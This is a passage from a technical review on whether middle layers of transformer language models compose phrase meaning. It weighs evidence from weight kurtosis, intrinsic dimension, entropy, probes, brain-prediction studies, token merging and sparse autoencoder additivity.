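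All of this evidence concerns activations, so it supports an optimiser effect on weights only by analogy. Ding suggests, without having tested it, that Adam's updates, which can behave as if they used only the sign of each gradient, may push weights away from zero and add to the unusual distributions in query and key matrices.

#### Learning rate and weight decay over a whole run

In Pythia, Ding's training budget (steps times peak learning rate times weight decay) ranges from 0.17 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model to 1.43 for the smallest. If the learning rate stayed at its peak, weight decay alone would shrink the initial weights to 84% of their size ($e^{-0.17}$) in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and to 24% ($e^{-1.43}$) in the smallest. The actual shrinkage from weight decay is smaller because the learning rate rises to its peak and then falls during training.

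Smaller Pythia models may therefore retain less of their Gaussian starting point, which would fit the lower $k$ that their fused query, key and value matrices tend to have. But the feed-forward matrices undergo the same decay and stay close to Gaussian, so losing the initial values can't be enough to change the shape. Ding also notes that OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same published learning rate and weight decay, but the typical size of their weights differs about fivefold. These settings apply to the whole model, so they could cause differences between layers only in combination with something that varies with depth, such as gradient size.

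#### The design of attention

Sharing key weights between query heads may limit how specialised those weights can become, which would fit the milder departures from a Gaussian in models with grouped-query attention. Ding also found tighter query and key distributions in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B than in those of Qwen2.5-14B, although both models share keys. Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, which may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

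Each model uses the same attention design in every layer, so the design alone wouldn't make layer 12 differ from layer 28, but what the heads learn might. Ding proposes that attention has to amplify some directions and suppress others to select particular words, and that this could change how query and key weights are distributed. Ding also points to earlier work that found specialised heads in middle layers, including induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. What the heads do could therefore explain the unusual middle layers of OLMo-1-7B, though Ding says the earlier work doesn't establish a link to the weight distribution. Even if there is a link, a head that copies a repeated string need not compose any meanings.

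#### Suppressed neurons

The best-supported explanation of a local depth pattern concerns Qwen2.5-7B, where weakened neurons account for much of the low $k$ in an early feed-forward layer. In Qwen's gated design, a neuron's contribution depends on the product of its gate, input and outgoing weights. Ding found that the weakened neurons have unusually small weights in all three matrices. Making all three ten times smaller reduces the contribution roughly a thousandfold, so the same small weights that change the layer's statistics also make these neurons contribute almost nothing to its output.

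### Using kurtosis to decide where to look

The best defense of the argument is to give up its conclusion and use kurtosis only to choose which parts of a model to study. A researcher can calculate weight statistics for every matrix in a model without any text or knowledge of what the model is for. If one layer stands out, that is a reason to study it with more intensive methods, even if the statistic alone can't show what the layer computes.

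The Qwen case shows that this can work. Ding started with unusual values of $k$ across whole models and traced them to a few early layers, then to individual neurons in one of those layers, without having to guess in advance that suppressed neurons were the cause. As a next step, Ding recommends measuring the activations of such neurons or removing the neurons from the model.

The reply is weaker for composition because no one has shown that layers with unusual weight statistics are more likely than other layers to compose meaning. Ding does not claim that $k$ is related to a model's behaviour or performance. Different statistics also point to different layers. In OLMo-2-7B, the lowest values of $k$ are near the bottom of the stack, far from either peak in vocabulary kurtosis, so a researcher looking for composition in this model would have to decide which statistic to trust.

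Kurtosis could still be useful as a screening tool. Researchers would use it to choose layers, then run the same tests of phrase meaning on those layers and on others. If they tested only the chosen layers, they couldn't tell whether any signs of composition were just as strong elsewhere. They would also need to know whether the unusual weights depend on meaningful language, which they could check by training an otherwise identical model on shuffled text.

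## What representations at different depths contain, and when they form

Middle and late layers differ more clearly in the activations they produce than in their weights. In most language models researchers have measured, the activations for different texts vary in the most directions between a fifth and two thirds of the way through the layers. Intermediate layers also tend to be more useful than the last layer for tasks such as sorting texts into categories. Composition could produce these patterns, but so could the gradual addition of context to each token.

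### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify a point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. In the same way, a layer's vectors may have 4,096 coordinates each but vary locally in only tens of directions.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, used an estimator called TwoNN. It needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour ($r_1$) and its second-nearest neighbour ($r_2$). Suppose points fill the surrounding region evenly in $d$ dimensions, so that the volume within a distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second, which gives

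$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, the median ratio is 1.41. In ten dimensions it is 1.07, and in fifty it is 1.01, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. For $n$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

Noise can distort the smallest distances, and the curvature of the sheet can distort large ones. Many studies of language models therefore use a generalised version, GRIDE, which compares the distances from a point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours. Researchers try several values of $k$ and choose one in a range where the estimate hardly changes.

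Each text usually contributes one point per layer, the vector at its last token, because in models that generate text only the last position has access to the whole text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token, and notes that every layer of a transformer produces vectors of the same length, which makes comparisons between layers more reliable than in many image networks.

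### Where the dimension peaks

Valeriani and colleagues mostly studied transformers trained on proteins and images, and averaged each layer's vectors over all positions to get one point per protein or image. In three protein models, the estimated dimension of these points peaked at about 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to a long plateau of 5 to 7 and rose again near the output. In the two larger image models, it peaked early, fell to a minimum about 40% of the way through the layers and then rose to a second, smaller peak. By the usual cut-offs, the main peak in all these models is in the early layers.

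They also measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours had the same label, to find the depth at which abstract categories were clearest. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. About 80% of neighbours matched in the plateau layers, compared with about 40% in the last hidden layer. For images, matches were most common at the minimum after the first peak. So in these models, categories were clearest where the dimension was low.

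Their work on text was preliminary. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the dimension had three peaks, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first minimum.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied text in more detail and linked meaning to the peak in estimated dimension. They ran sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, through five models with 32 layers and roughly 7 billion parameters each. In four models, the estimated dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 (0.19 to 0.63 of the depth). In OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23 (0.53 to 0.72). All five models had a second peak near the output, and in OLMo-7B it was as high as the first.

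Cheng and colleagues then trained small probes at each layer. In three tasks, the probe had to detect swapped words, a word that made the sentence incoherent, or two events in an implausible order. Accuracy on these tasks was generally at or near its maximum within the peak. Over the same layers, accuracy fell on recovering the sentence's length and identifying particular words in it.

This makes it unlikely that the peak occurs simply because the model retains the input words. However, the words may still be present in a form that a small probe can't decode, and accuracy at identifying them tended to rise again after the peak.

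Once probe accuracy on the syntax and meaning tasks had levelled off, it stayed roughly constant through the last layer, and so did the accuracy of probes for sentiment and toxicity. We should expect this if the middle layers compose meaning, because their output stays in the residual stream. But it also means that high accuracy at layer 15 or layer 28 doesn't show whether that layer composes meaning or merely passes it on.

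To compare layers without choosing a task, Cheng and colleagues took each text's nearest neighbour in one layer and calculated its rank by distance in another. Texts that were neighbours in the peak layers were often far apart in the first layer. The peak layers of different models also tended to have the same texts as neighbours. Separately trained models therefore seem to arrange texts in similar ways at this stage, although some layers outside the peak matched just as closely.

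The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether meaning goes with a peak or a trough in dimension, probably in part because their methods differ. A trained probe can rely on a few useful directions, while a nearest-neighbour test counts every direction, so dimensions unrelated to the label can lower a nearest-neighbour score without hurting a probe. Averaging over positions also gives a different vector from taking the last token. Given these conflicting results, it is risky to identify the layer richest in meaning from its dimension alone.

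#### Shuffled text

Cheng and colleagues also shuffled all the tokens in each corpus and cut the result into new 20-token sequences. For these sequences, the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer, so the peak depends on some kind of structure in the text.

Shuffling words across a whole corpus removes topic and familiar phrases as well as grammar, because the words in each new sequence come from unrelated documents. A model that only tracked topics and common word pairs would therefore also have less to represent. Shuffling words within each sentence would keep most of the topic information, so it would be a more specific test of composition.

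Models whose peak began later also tended to predict the next token worse, with a correlation of 0.65. The 15 data points are combinations of model and corpus, but they cover only five models, and three of them come from OPT, whose peak is unusually late. The result fits the idea that an early analysis leaves more layers for refining the prediction, but five models are too few to test it properly.

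### Sentences with nearly the same words

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the intrinsic dimension for sentences that differ in structure but share most of their words. The six models tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters.

In one comparison, the simpler sentences joined four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The more complex ones replaced "and" with "that", so each clause was nested inside the one before it. The estimated dimension was similar for both types in the lower layers. It then became higher for the nested sentences, typically within or just before the model's peak for ordinary text, and stayed higher in the layers after that. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference began considerably earlier.

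Other structures gave different curves. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" places a relative clause between the subject and its verb, which makes it harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". Sentences of the harder type had a higher dimension before the main peak, but afterwards the difference disappeared or, in four models, reversed. Sentences in which a relative clause could describe either of two people had a slightly higher dimension at most depths than unambiguous sentences.

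The comparison of "and" with "that" is the strongest evidence here for a link between the peak and sentence structure, because memory of the individual words can't explain the result. Baroni and colleagues also found that in five of the six models, the vectors for nested sentences came to predict the arrangement of the "and" sentences better than the reverse. This makes sense if the nested version contains an extra fact, which is what the blacksmith is babbling. When the researchers removed layers one at a time, four models were noticeably more sensitive to losing layers in the peak.

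But the nested sentences are also odd, with people babbling that others are doubting that others are writing. Every model predicted the more complex sentences less accurately, and Baroni and colleagues cite earlier work that links dimension to unpredictability. They also took their measurements at the last token, which is in a nested clause in one version and a separate clause in the other. A model that tracked which kind of clause it was in, without composing the meaning of the whole sentence, might produce some of the same difference.

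### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the peak can't be a peak in intrinsic dimension. Their proof uses the fact that the layers of most neural networks are Lipschitz functions, which means that there is a limit to how much they can stretch the distance between two points:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le C \lVert x - y \rVert$$

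A function of this kind can fold or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet estimates of it rise in almost every study.

They give an even simpler argument for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so texts of finite length can produce only separate points, which have dimension zero. Applying the same function to every text can't change that, so the true dimension is zero in every layer.

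An estimator can still give a higher number after a layer has crumpled the sheet. In a tight ball of paper, many of a point's nearest neighbours in a sparse sample will be on other folds, so the sample looks three-dimensional although the sheet is still two-dimensional. The estimates could therefore reflect a real property of how texts are arranged at the distances measured, even if "intrinsic dimension" is the wrong name for it.

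Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model adds each text's specific context to its last token, which moves the texts apart. The estimates also followed nearly the same curve as a measure of how evenly the variation between texts is spread over linear directions.

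If this is right, the peak is still a repeatable difference between layers, and the results on shuffled and nested sentences still need an explanation. But a rising curve would then show only that the model is distinguishing texts in more ways, which it could do by adding context without composing any phrases.

### Entropy within a text

Skean and colleagues use entropy to measure how varied the token vectors within a single text are. Put one token's vector in each row of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. In the form they typically use, the entropy is

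$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the entropy is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If all the vectors point in the same direction, it is 0.

Skean and colleagues found that this entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia-410M and then recovers. The dip was bigger in larger Pythia models. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT and changed less with depth in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

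A dip in the middle may seem to contradict the peak in dimension, but the measures compare different vectors.

| Measure | Vectors compared | Around the middle | Towards the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | Last tokens of different texts | High | Lower, often with a smaller second peak |
| Entropy across texts | Last tokens of different texts | High | Lower |
| Entropy within a text, Pythia | All the tokens of one text | Low | Higher |

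Together, these results suggest that tokens from the same text become more alike in the middle layers while different texts become easier to tell apart. This would happen if the model built a representation of the whole text and spread it over many positions, or if every position merely picked up the text's topic.

A single very long vector could also cause the dip. Adding one perpendicular vector 100 times as long as the others to the 100-token example lowers the entropy from 4.6 to about 0.1, even though the original vectors don't change. The extreme values that Conjecture found in Pythia's residual stream shrink in the last few layers, where the entropy recovers, so they may cause part of the dip.

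Skean and colleagues also found the dip in an image model that predicts each patch from the patches before it, but not in four image transformers with other training objectives. They conclude that predicting the next item in a sequence causes the dip. In Pythia, repeating tokens in the input lowered the entropy of the middle layers, as we would expect if those layers register redundancy.

#### Usefulness for other tasks

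Skean and colleagues tested whether the middle layers are more useful by using the vectors from each layer for 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. An intermediate layer did better than the last layer on nearly every task. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports an advantage of at least 2% in each of three models.

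Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores favours the intermediate ones, which could explain some of a 2% advantage but hardly one of 16%. The larger advantages are good evidence that the last layer is a poor general-purpose summary of a text. This may be because the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token, even if the middle layers do nothing special. Tasks like these can often be done from a text's topic and vocabulary, so a model can succeed without composing the meanings of the text's sentences.

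It isn't clear whether low entropy is an advantage. As with kurtosis, researchers have interpreted both high and low values favourably. *Does Representation Matter?* found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and scores on a broad knowledge test across the layers of Llama3-8B, which suggests that lower entropy is better. But Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in a Qwen model trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning than in the standard version, which they interpreted as a sign that the model keeps more context for reasoning.

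### Probes on very short texts

Bogdan's probes test for more specific information. He used very short texts to limit context beyond the items of interest. For single objects, he gave the model a text such as "An apple", recorded the activations at the last token and trained a classifier to predict whether the object had a property such as being edible. He used 300 objects and 20 properties.

For pairs, he used texts such as "A church and organ" and predicted how likely people thought they were to find the object in that place. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions were best around layer 11 (0.39), several layers later than the peak for single objects.

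In another test, the classifier had to predict whether an animal would eat a food it was paired with. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. A classifier that had learned only "plants get eaten" from the herbivores would do worse than chance on the carnivores. Accuracy was above chance, and highest at about the same depth as for objects and places, so the activations there contain information about how the two items fit together. This is better evidence of combination than a probe for either item alone. But the information could come from associations between particular animals and foods, and "eats" isn't part of the meaning of the text.

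Bogdan used 50 analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". He made invalid versions by swapping the last two items, which leaves both pairs related but reverses one of them. A classifier needs all four items to detect the error. The analogy tests peaked at around layer 12 (0.43), compared with layer 10 for pairs from the same dataset. The order fits a hierarchy, but a two-layer gap from 50 analogies is weak evidence for separate stages.

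To find out what later layers retain, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the items and probed the last word of the filler. Classifiers still recovered information about the items well above chance, and they performed best in deeper layers than without the filler. The filler was the same every time, so it gave the model no new information about the items to combine. Late layers can therefore contain specific facts from much earlier in a text, and a probe's success there may reflect memory of the context more than abstraction.

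The two peaks in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B appeared in all four of Bogdan's experiments on pairs and analogies. They also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that activates only part of its network for each token. Between the peaks, information about items from before the filler became easier to read. The model may first process nearby words and then combine the result with the wider context, or it may use the wider context to revise its first interpretation, but Bogdan doesn't claim to have established the explanation.

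If the peaks do mark composition, much of it happens earlier in these large models than the compositional account predicts. The first peak (0.15 to 0.20) is in the early layers, and the second (0.31 to 0.41) is at the start of the middle layers. The cause of the double peak is uncertain. Bogdan attributes it to model size, but his two Llama models differ in more than size, because Llama 3.3 was available only in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

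### Predicting brain activity

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) compares the layers of language models with brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. Three people each listened to about 20 hours in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Nine others listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each layer of six language models, the researchers fitted a linear function to predict brain responses from the layer's activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with actual responses to new material.

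The layers that best predicted brain activity were at relative depths of 0.4 to 0.7, whereas the last layer was always best at predicting the next token. Layers with a higher estimated dimension also tended to predict brain activity better. Across the layers of the language models, the rank correlation between estimated dimension and brain prediction was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrode recordings. Including three speech models lowered these correlations to 0.72 and 0.43.

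This is strong evidence that middle layers contain something relevant to human language processing that is harder to extract from the last layer, but weaker evidence about what it is. Brain responses to a story depend on the meanings of individual words, the topic, the earlier context and how words combine. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello acknowledge that dimension doesn't identify the features involved, and cite earlier work suggesting that word meanings play a special role. If so, the brain results could peak in the layers where word meanings are clearest, even if the model combines words into phrases in other layers.

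They also tested whether high dimension is enough by itself to predict fMRI responses. They gave each word a random vector and built random features of increasing dimension from it. The correlation of these features with fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, while model layers of lower dimension exceeded 0.1. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features, which also means it can't be treated as a direct measure of composition.

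In one experiment, fine-tuning a speech model to predict fMRI responses increased both its estimated dimension and the information about meaning that probes found in it. This doesn't show that either one depends on composition, and the experiment didn't include a text-based language model.

They also found that measures of dimension based on straight directions predicted brain results less well than the nearest-neighbour estimate. That estimate may therefore contain some additional information about the arrangement of texts, even if its usual name is misleading. This is relevant to Schulte and Rügamer's proposal that the peak is just a wide spread of variation over straight directions.

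### When the differences form in training

The peak in dimension develops during training and is absent in untrained models. Cheng and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the estimated dimension rose in every layer as training went on, and the peak became sharper.

The brain study followed the same model from training step 1,000 to step 143,000. The layer with the highest dimension changed during training before settling at layer 13 of 32 (0.41). By the end, layer 13 best predicted the fMRI data and layer 12 best predicted the electrode data. The agreement suggests that the peak's position isn't simply built into the architecture. Across layers and checkpoints, dimension and fMRI prediction had a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because many abilities improve during training, so two measures can rise together without a direct connection.

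In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that the earliest layers changed very little after the first phase of training. The middle layers changed most: their entropy fell steadily, and the path from one token's vector to the next became smoother. They think the stability of the earliest layers supports the view that these layers mainly join word pieces.

Valeriani and colleagues saw a similar order in models trained on other kinds of data. In a protein model trained for 500,000 steps, the early peak had formed by step 10,000, while the rest of the curve still resembled that of an untrained model. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the dimension fell in the plateau layers and rose in the last ones. In an image model, the early peak also formed first, followed by a second peak in the last third of the stack.

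The evidence therefore supports a partial bottom-up order, in which early layers reach their final geometry before the rest. It doesn't establish that middle layers settle before late ones, because middle and late layers changed over the same period in the protein model, and Skean and colleagues mainly compared early layers with middle ones.

Dimension and entropy are also incomplete measures of whether a layer has settled. If training rotated all of a layer's vectors together, the distances between them and the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ would stay the same, so both curves would be flat even though the vectors had changed. The distribution of the weights has a similar limitation, since in Pythia it stays nearly fixed while the weights' directions keep changing. Comparing a layer's vectors at each checkpoint directly with their final values is a better test.

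Activations in lower layers would probably tend to stabilize earlier in training than those in higher layers, even in a model that composed nothing. Each layer takes the combined output of the layers below as its input, so its activations usually change when theirs do, even if its own weights stay the same. A middle layer could therefore have learned its final function well before its activations stop changing.

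## Tests of phrase meaning, layer by layer

Studies that test phrase meaning directly disagree about which layers it forms in, partly because they test different things. Models seem to retrieve the meanings of idioms in the first few layers, probes on adjective-noun phrases do best in intermediate layers, and sentences separate most cleanly by meaning in later ones. A study that merged words into phrases inside the model found no fixed layer where composition happens. Comparisons between depths are also biased, because a change to a late layer can disrupt fewer subsequent layers.

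### Controlling for shared words

Phrases that share words often have similar meanings, so a model can seem to compare phrases when it is only comparing words. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tried to separate phrase meaning from word overlap. They correlated people's similarity ratings for pairs of two-word phrases with the similarity of the model's vectors at each layer. They also trained a classifier to recognise paraphrases. The negative examples were random pairs, which rarely share words, so counting shared words would often have given the right answer.

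Performance dropped sharply in the controlled versions of both tests, where shared words no longer revealed the answer. The gap between "law school" and "school law" described earlier comes from this work. In their follow-up, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), Yu and Ettinger take the drop as a sign that the models lack knowledge of phrase meaning beyond the individual words. Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that further training on sentence pairs with many shared words brought only minor improvements.

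Their survey also reports which layers did best in the 2020 study. For phrases on their own, the best layers were early in three models, in the middle for BERT and late in DistilBERT. For phrases inside sentences, the middle layers were generally best in all five models. The second result favours the compositional account, but a layer's high score is weak evidence of composition if it mostly reflects shared words.

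Liu and Neubig (2022) instead predicted phrase vectors from the vectors of their parts. Simply adding the parts' vectors came very close to the real phrase vectors, which is compatible with the failure on "school law".

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied a similar control to whole sentences in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each test item has three sentences. In one item, the first sentence is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", the paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The distractor shares all its words with the first sentence but describes a different scene.

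If $a$, $p$ and $q$ are the vectors of the first sentence, the paraphrase and the distractor, a layer passes when

$$d(a,p) < \min\{d(a,q),\ d(p,q)\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors after scaling both to length 1. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time. The researchers used 4,752 sets of image captions and 125,000 sets of short factual prompts. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without training to follow instructions, and two models trained specifically to produce vectors for comparing texts.

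With the average of all the tokens' vectors, the pass rate often dipped around the middle layers and then recovered. With only the last token's vector, it usually stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. The models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in later layers, and they still often failed on the captions.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at each position. Its accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. This makes the dip more surprising, because the vectors had not become better at representing meaning in the layers where the words were hardest to identify. Scores on standard tests of classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped in the middle layers, although clustering generally improved with depth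 and reranking hardly changed.

Rizwan and colleagues place the dip in performance at 40% to 60% of the depth, or about layers 11 to 17 in a 28-layer model. This overlaps with the dip in entropy within a text, but one of their models showed a similar dip in performance while its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy can't fully explain the result. The result also conflicts with Skean and colleagues, who found that the best layer for such tasks is often near the middle. The two studies used different models, which may partly explain the conflict.

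This is evidence against the location claim. If the middle layers had built the meaning of each sentence, and that meaning strongly shaped the vectors, paraphrases should be close together in those layers, not only in later ones.

Some failures in the lowest layers are unavoidable, though, because an average of word vectors ignores word order. Before the first layer, the spoon and cupcake sentence and its distractor have identical vectors, so passing at a later layer shows that interactions between the words have changed the vectors.

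#### Can composed meaning be present without dominating?

Composed meaning could still be present in the middle layers but affect similarity less than wording does. Suppose the paraphrase is 3 units from the first sentence because its wording differs. The distractor has the same wording but a different meaning, which puts it 2 units away in another direction. The distractor is closer, so the layer fails the test, but a probe that used only the direction for meaning would tell the paraphrase and the distractor apart.

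This reply is plausible. Cheng and colleagues found that trained probes could detect swapped words and implausible orders of events in the middle layers, which a nearest-neighbour test might have missed. The dip on classification tasks is some evidence against the reply, because those tasks use a trained linear classifier. But many of them depend on topic or sentiment, so they may not need the kind of composed meaning the defender means.

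The models trained to compare texts were nearly perfect on the factual prompts, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. They still struggled on the captions when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as which object the child was holding. If composed meaning was easy to extract, training for similarity should have made it more prominent. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that such training instead rewards using the easiest available cue, often a change in the main object.

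Wording affects models' predictions as well as the distances between their vectors. When Rizwan and colleagues edited a model's weights to change one fact, the top prediction changed for 57% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49% of those with different wording. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

If the defender is right that composed meaning can be present without affecting similarity, then high similarity between paraphrases in a middle layer would also be weak evidence for composition. The defender would have to rely on probes with strict controls, or on interventions.

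### Merging words inside the model

Aljaafari and colleagues intervened directly, using the word-level and phrase-level merging introduced earlier. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of a word's or phrase's tokens with one vector, then ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. They reasoned that merging a phrase should do little harm if the layer already treats it as a unit.

An automatic parser identified the phrases. The combined vector was the sum, the mean, the largest value of each coordinate, or the vector of the last token. The eight models tested came from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 124 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to name the word that fits a definition, a synonym or a more general term.

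They scored only questions that the unmodified model had answered correctly, so every drop in accuracy is measured from 100%. This leaves out most of the questions. For example, Llama3-8B originally got 25% of the definitions right, and GPT-2 small got 7%.

The table gives the percentage-point drops on the definition task when the merged vector was the mean. Each column is a depth in the stack.

| Model and merged units | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
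|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, words | 25 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, words | 12 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-2 large, phrases | 90 | 78 | 42 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, phrases | 94 | 90 | 75 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on the task, phrases | 87 | 63 | 15 | 7 |

Merging phrases did far more damage than merging words. In Gemma and the Llama models, the damage was so severe that the paper omits the results. Merging words was also very harmful in the other two tasks, which have much shorter prompts. On the synonym task, Llama3-8B lost nearly 100 points at the start of the stack, 84 a quarter of the way through and 51 three quarters of the way through.

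Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the depth of the model rather than reliably localised at any fixed layer. In most of their plots, accuracy fell in the early and middle layers, partly recovered and then fell again, which is hard to reconcile with a single composing stage. They suggest that training to predict the next token encourages models to keep information about separate tokens for as long as possible and combine it late. They did not test this interpretation by training models differently.

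#### What the drops can and can't show

The design limits what we can learn about phrases in three ways. First, a model may still use the separate words after composing a phrase's meaning. The vector at "dog" could carry the meaning of "guide dog" while later layers still use the vector at "guide". Merging the two vectors would then cause errors even though the model had already composed the phrase's meaning.

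Another problem is that drops should shrink with depth even in a model that composes nothing. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so merging words earlier in the prompt at that depth can't change the answer. Merging phrases at the end of the stack can also cause a large drop that has nothing to do with composition. Qwen2.5-3B lost 62 points there when the merged vector was the mean, but only 2 when it was the last token's vector. The mean blends the final position with its neighbours just before the model uses it, which damages the prediction directly.

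Aljaafari and colleagues avoided this problem for words by comparing them with random groups of tokens at the same depth. They used fine-tuned models and averaged over the four ways of merging. At 25% of the depth, Llama3-3B kept 69% of its accuracy when they merged the pieces of real words and 39% when they merged random groups. At 75% of the depth, it kept 85% and 77%. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original length usually changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so the change in length isn't the main cause of the lost accuracy.

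These controls are good evidence that the models treat words differently from arbitrary groups of tokens, even a quarter of the way up the layers. But the location claim is about phrases, so testing it requires the same comparison between real phrases and random groups of neighbouring words, at every layer. If the advantage of real phrases appeared in the middle layers, that would support the claim.

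The third problem is with the last-token results, which Aljaafari and colleagues take as evidence that the last token summarizes a unit poorly. Keeping only the last piece of each word at 25% of the depth lowered the score on definitions by 95 points for Llama3-8B and 89 for Gemma-2B, but by less than 20 for GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5-3B. One possible explanation is that Llama and Gemma normally receive a special token at the start of each text, and models often depend heavily on that position. If the procedure merged this token with the first word, keeping only the last piece would have deleted it. This is speculation, but it would also explain why merging shortened definitions by 10% in Llama and only 3% in GPT-2, even though Llama should split fewer words because its vocabulary is larger.

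Given these limits, the results fit gradual composition but don't rule out a middle stage in some models. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, merging phrases caused 63 points of damage at 25% of the depth and 15 points at 75%. Composition between those depths could explain the drop, but only the missing phrase control could show how much of it comes from having fewer layers left.

### Adding up the effects of features

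*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, October 2026) measured how much having fewer layers left to run can affect a comparison between depths. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned list. Researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as a country's name. The study tested whether the effects of several features on the model's output are additive.

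For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token position and removed random subsets of them. After each removal they ran the remaining layers and recorded a score, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct verb. They then fitted an additive model, in which each feature has one fixed effect:

$$\hat g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i$$

where $S$ is the set of features left in place. Their measure, which they call $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, is the share of the variation in the true score $g$ that the best additive model can't explain:

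$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{E\left[(g(S)-\hat g(S))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

Suppose there are only two features, and the score is 0 with neither, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 9 with both. The separate effects add up to 5, so the interaction contributes the other 4. Over the four equally likely subsets, the score has a variance of 11.25 and the additive fit has a mean squared error of 1, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is about 0.09. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ can therefore be low even when there is a large interaction that affects the score only when both features are present.

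At the main layer tested in each of three models, the median was between 0.015 and 0.082 across six tasks, and most of the variation was additive. The measure fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer. For factual prompts in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.27 at layer 8 of 32 to 0.06 at layer 24. This decrease doesn't by itself show that features in late layers already stand for finished meanings and no longer need to interact.

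The random-rotation control shows why that would be premature. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random blends that covered the same directions and added up to the same total, but there was no reason for any one blend to represent a separate concept. These blends also became more additive in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the trend comes from how much computation remains after the intervention.

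If the rest of the model were a linear function of the activation plus a constant, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ would be exactly zero for both features and blends. Each layer after the intervention adds nonlinear steps in which contributions can interact, so intervening early leaves more opportunities for a large residual to arise.

The amount of remaining computation doesn't fully explain these results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual on a number-comparison task fell from 0.32 at layer 8 (depth 0.25) to 0.06 at layer 21 (0.66), then rose to 0.21 at layer 27 (0.84). Having fewer layers left can't explain that rise. The learned features were also more additive than the blends in all 33 comparisons across models, tasks and layers, so this advantage isn't specific to the middle layers.

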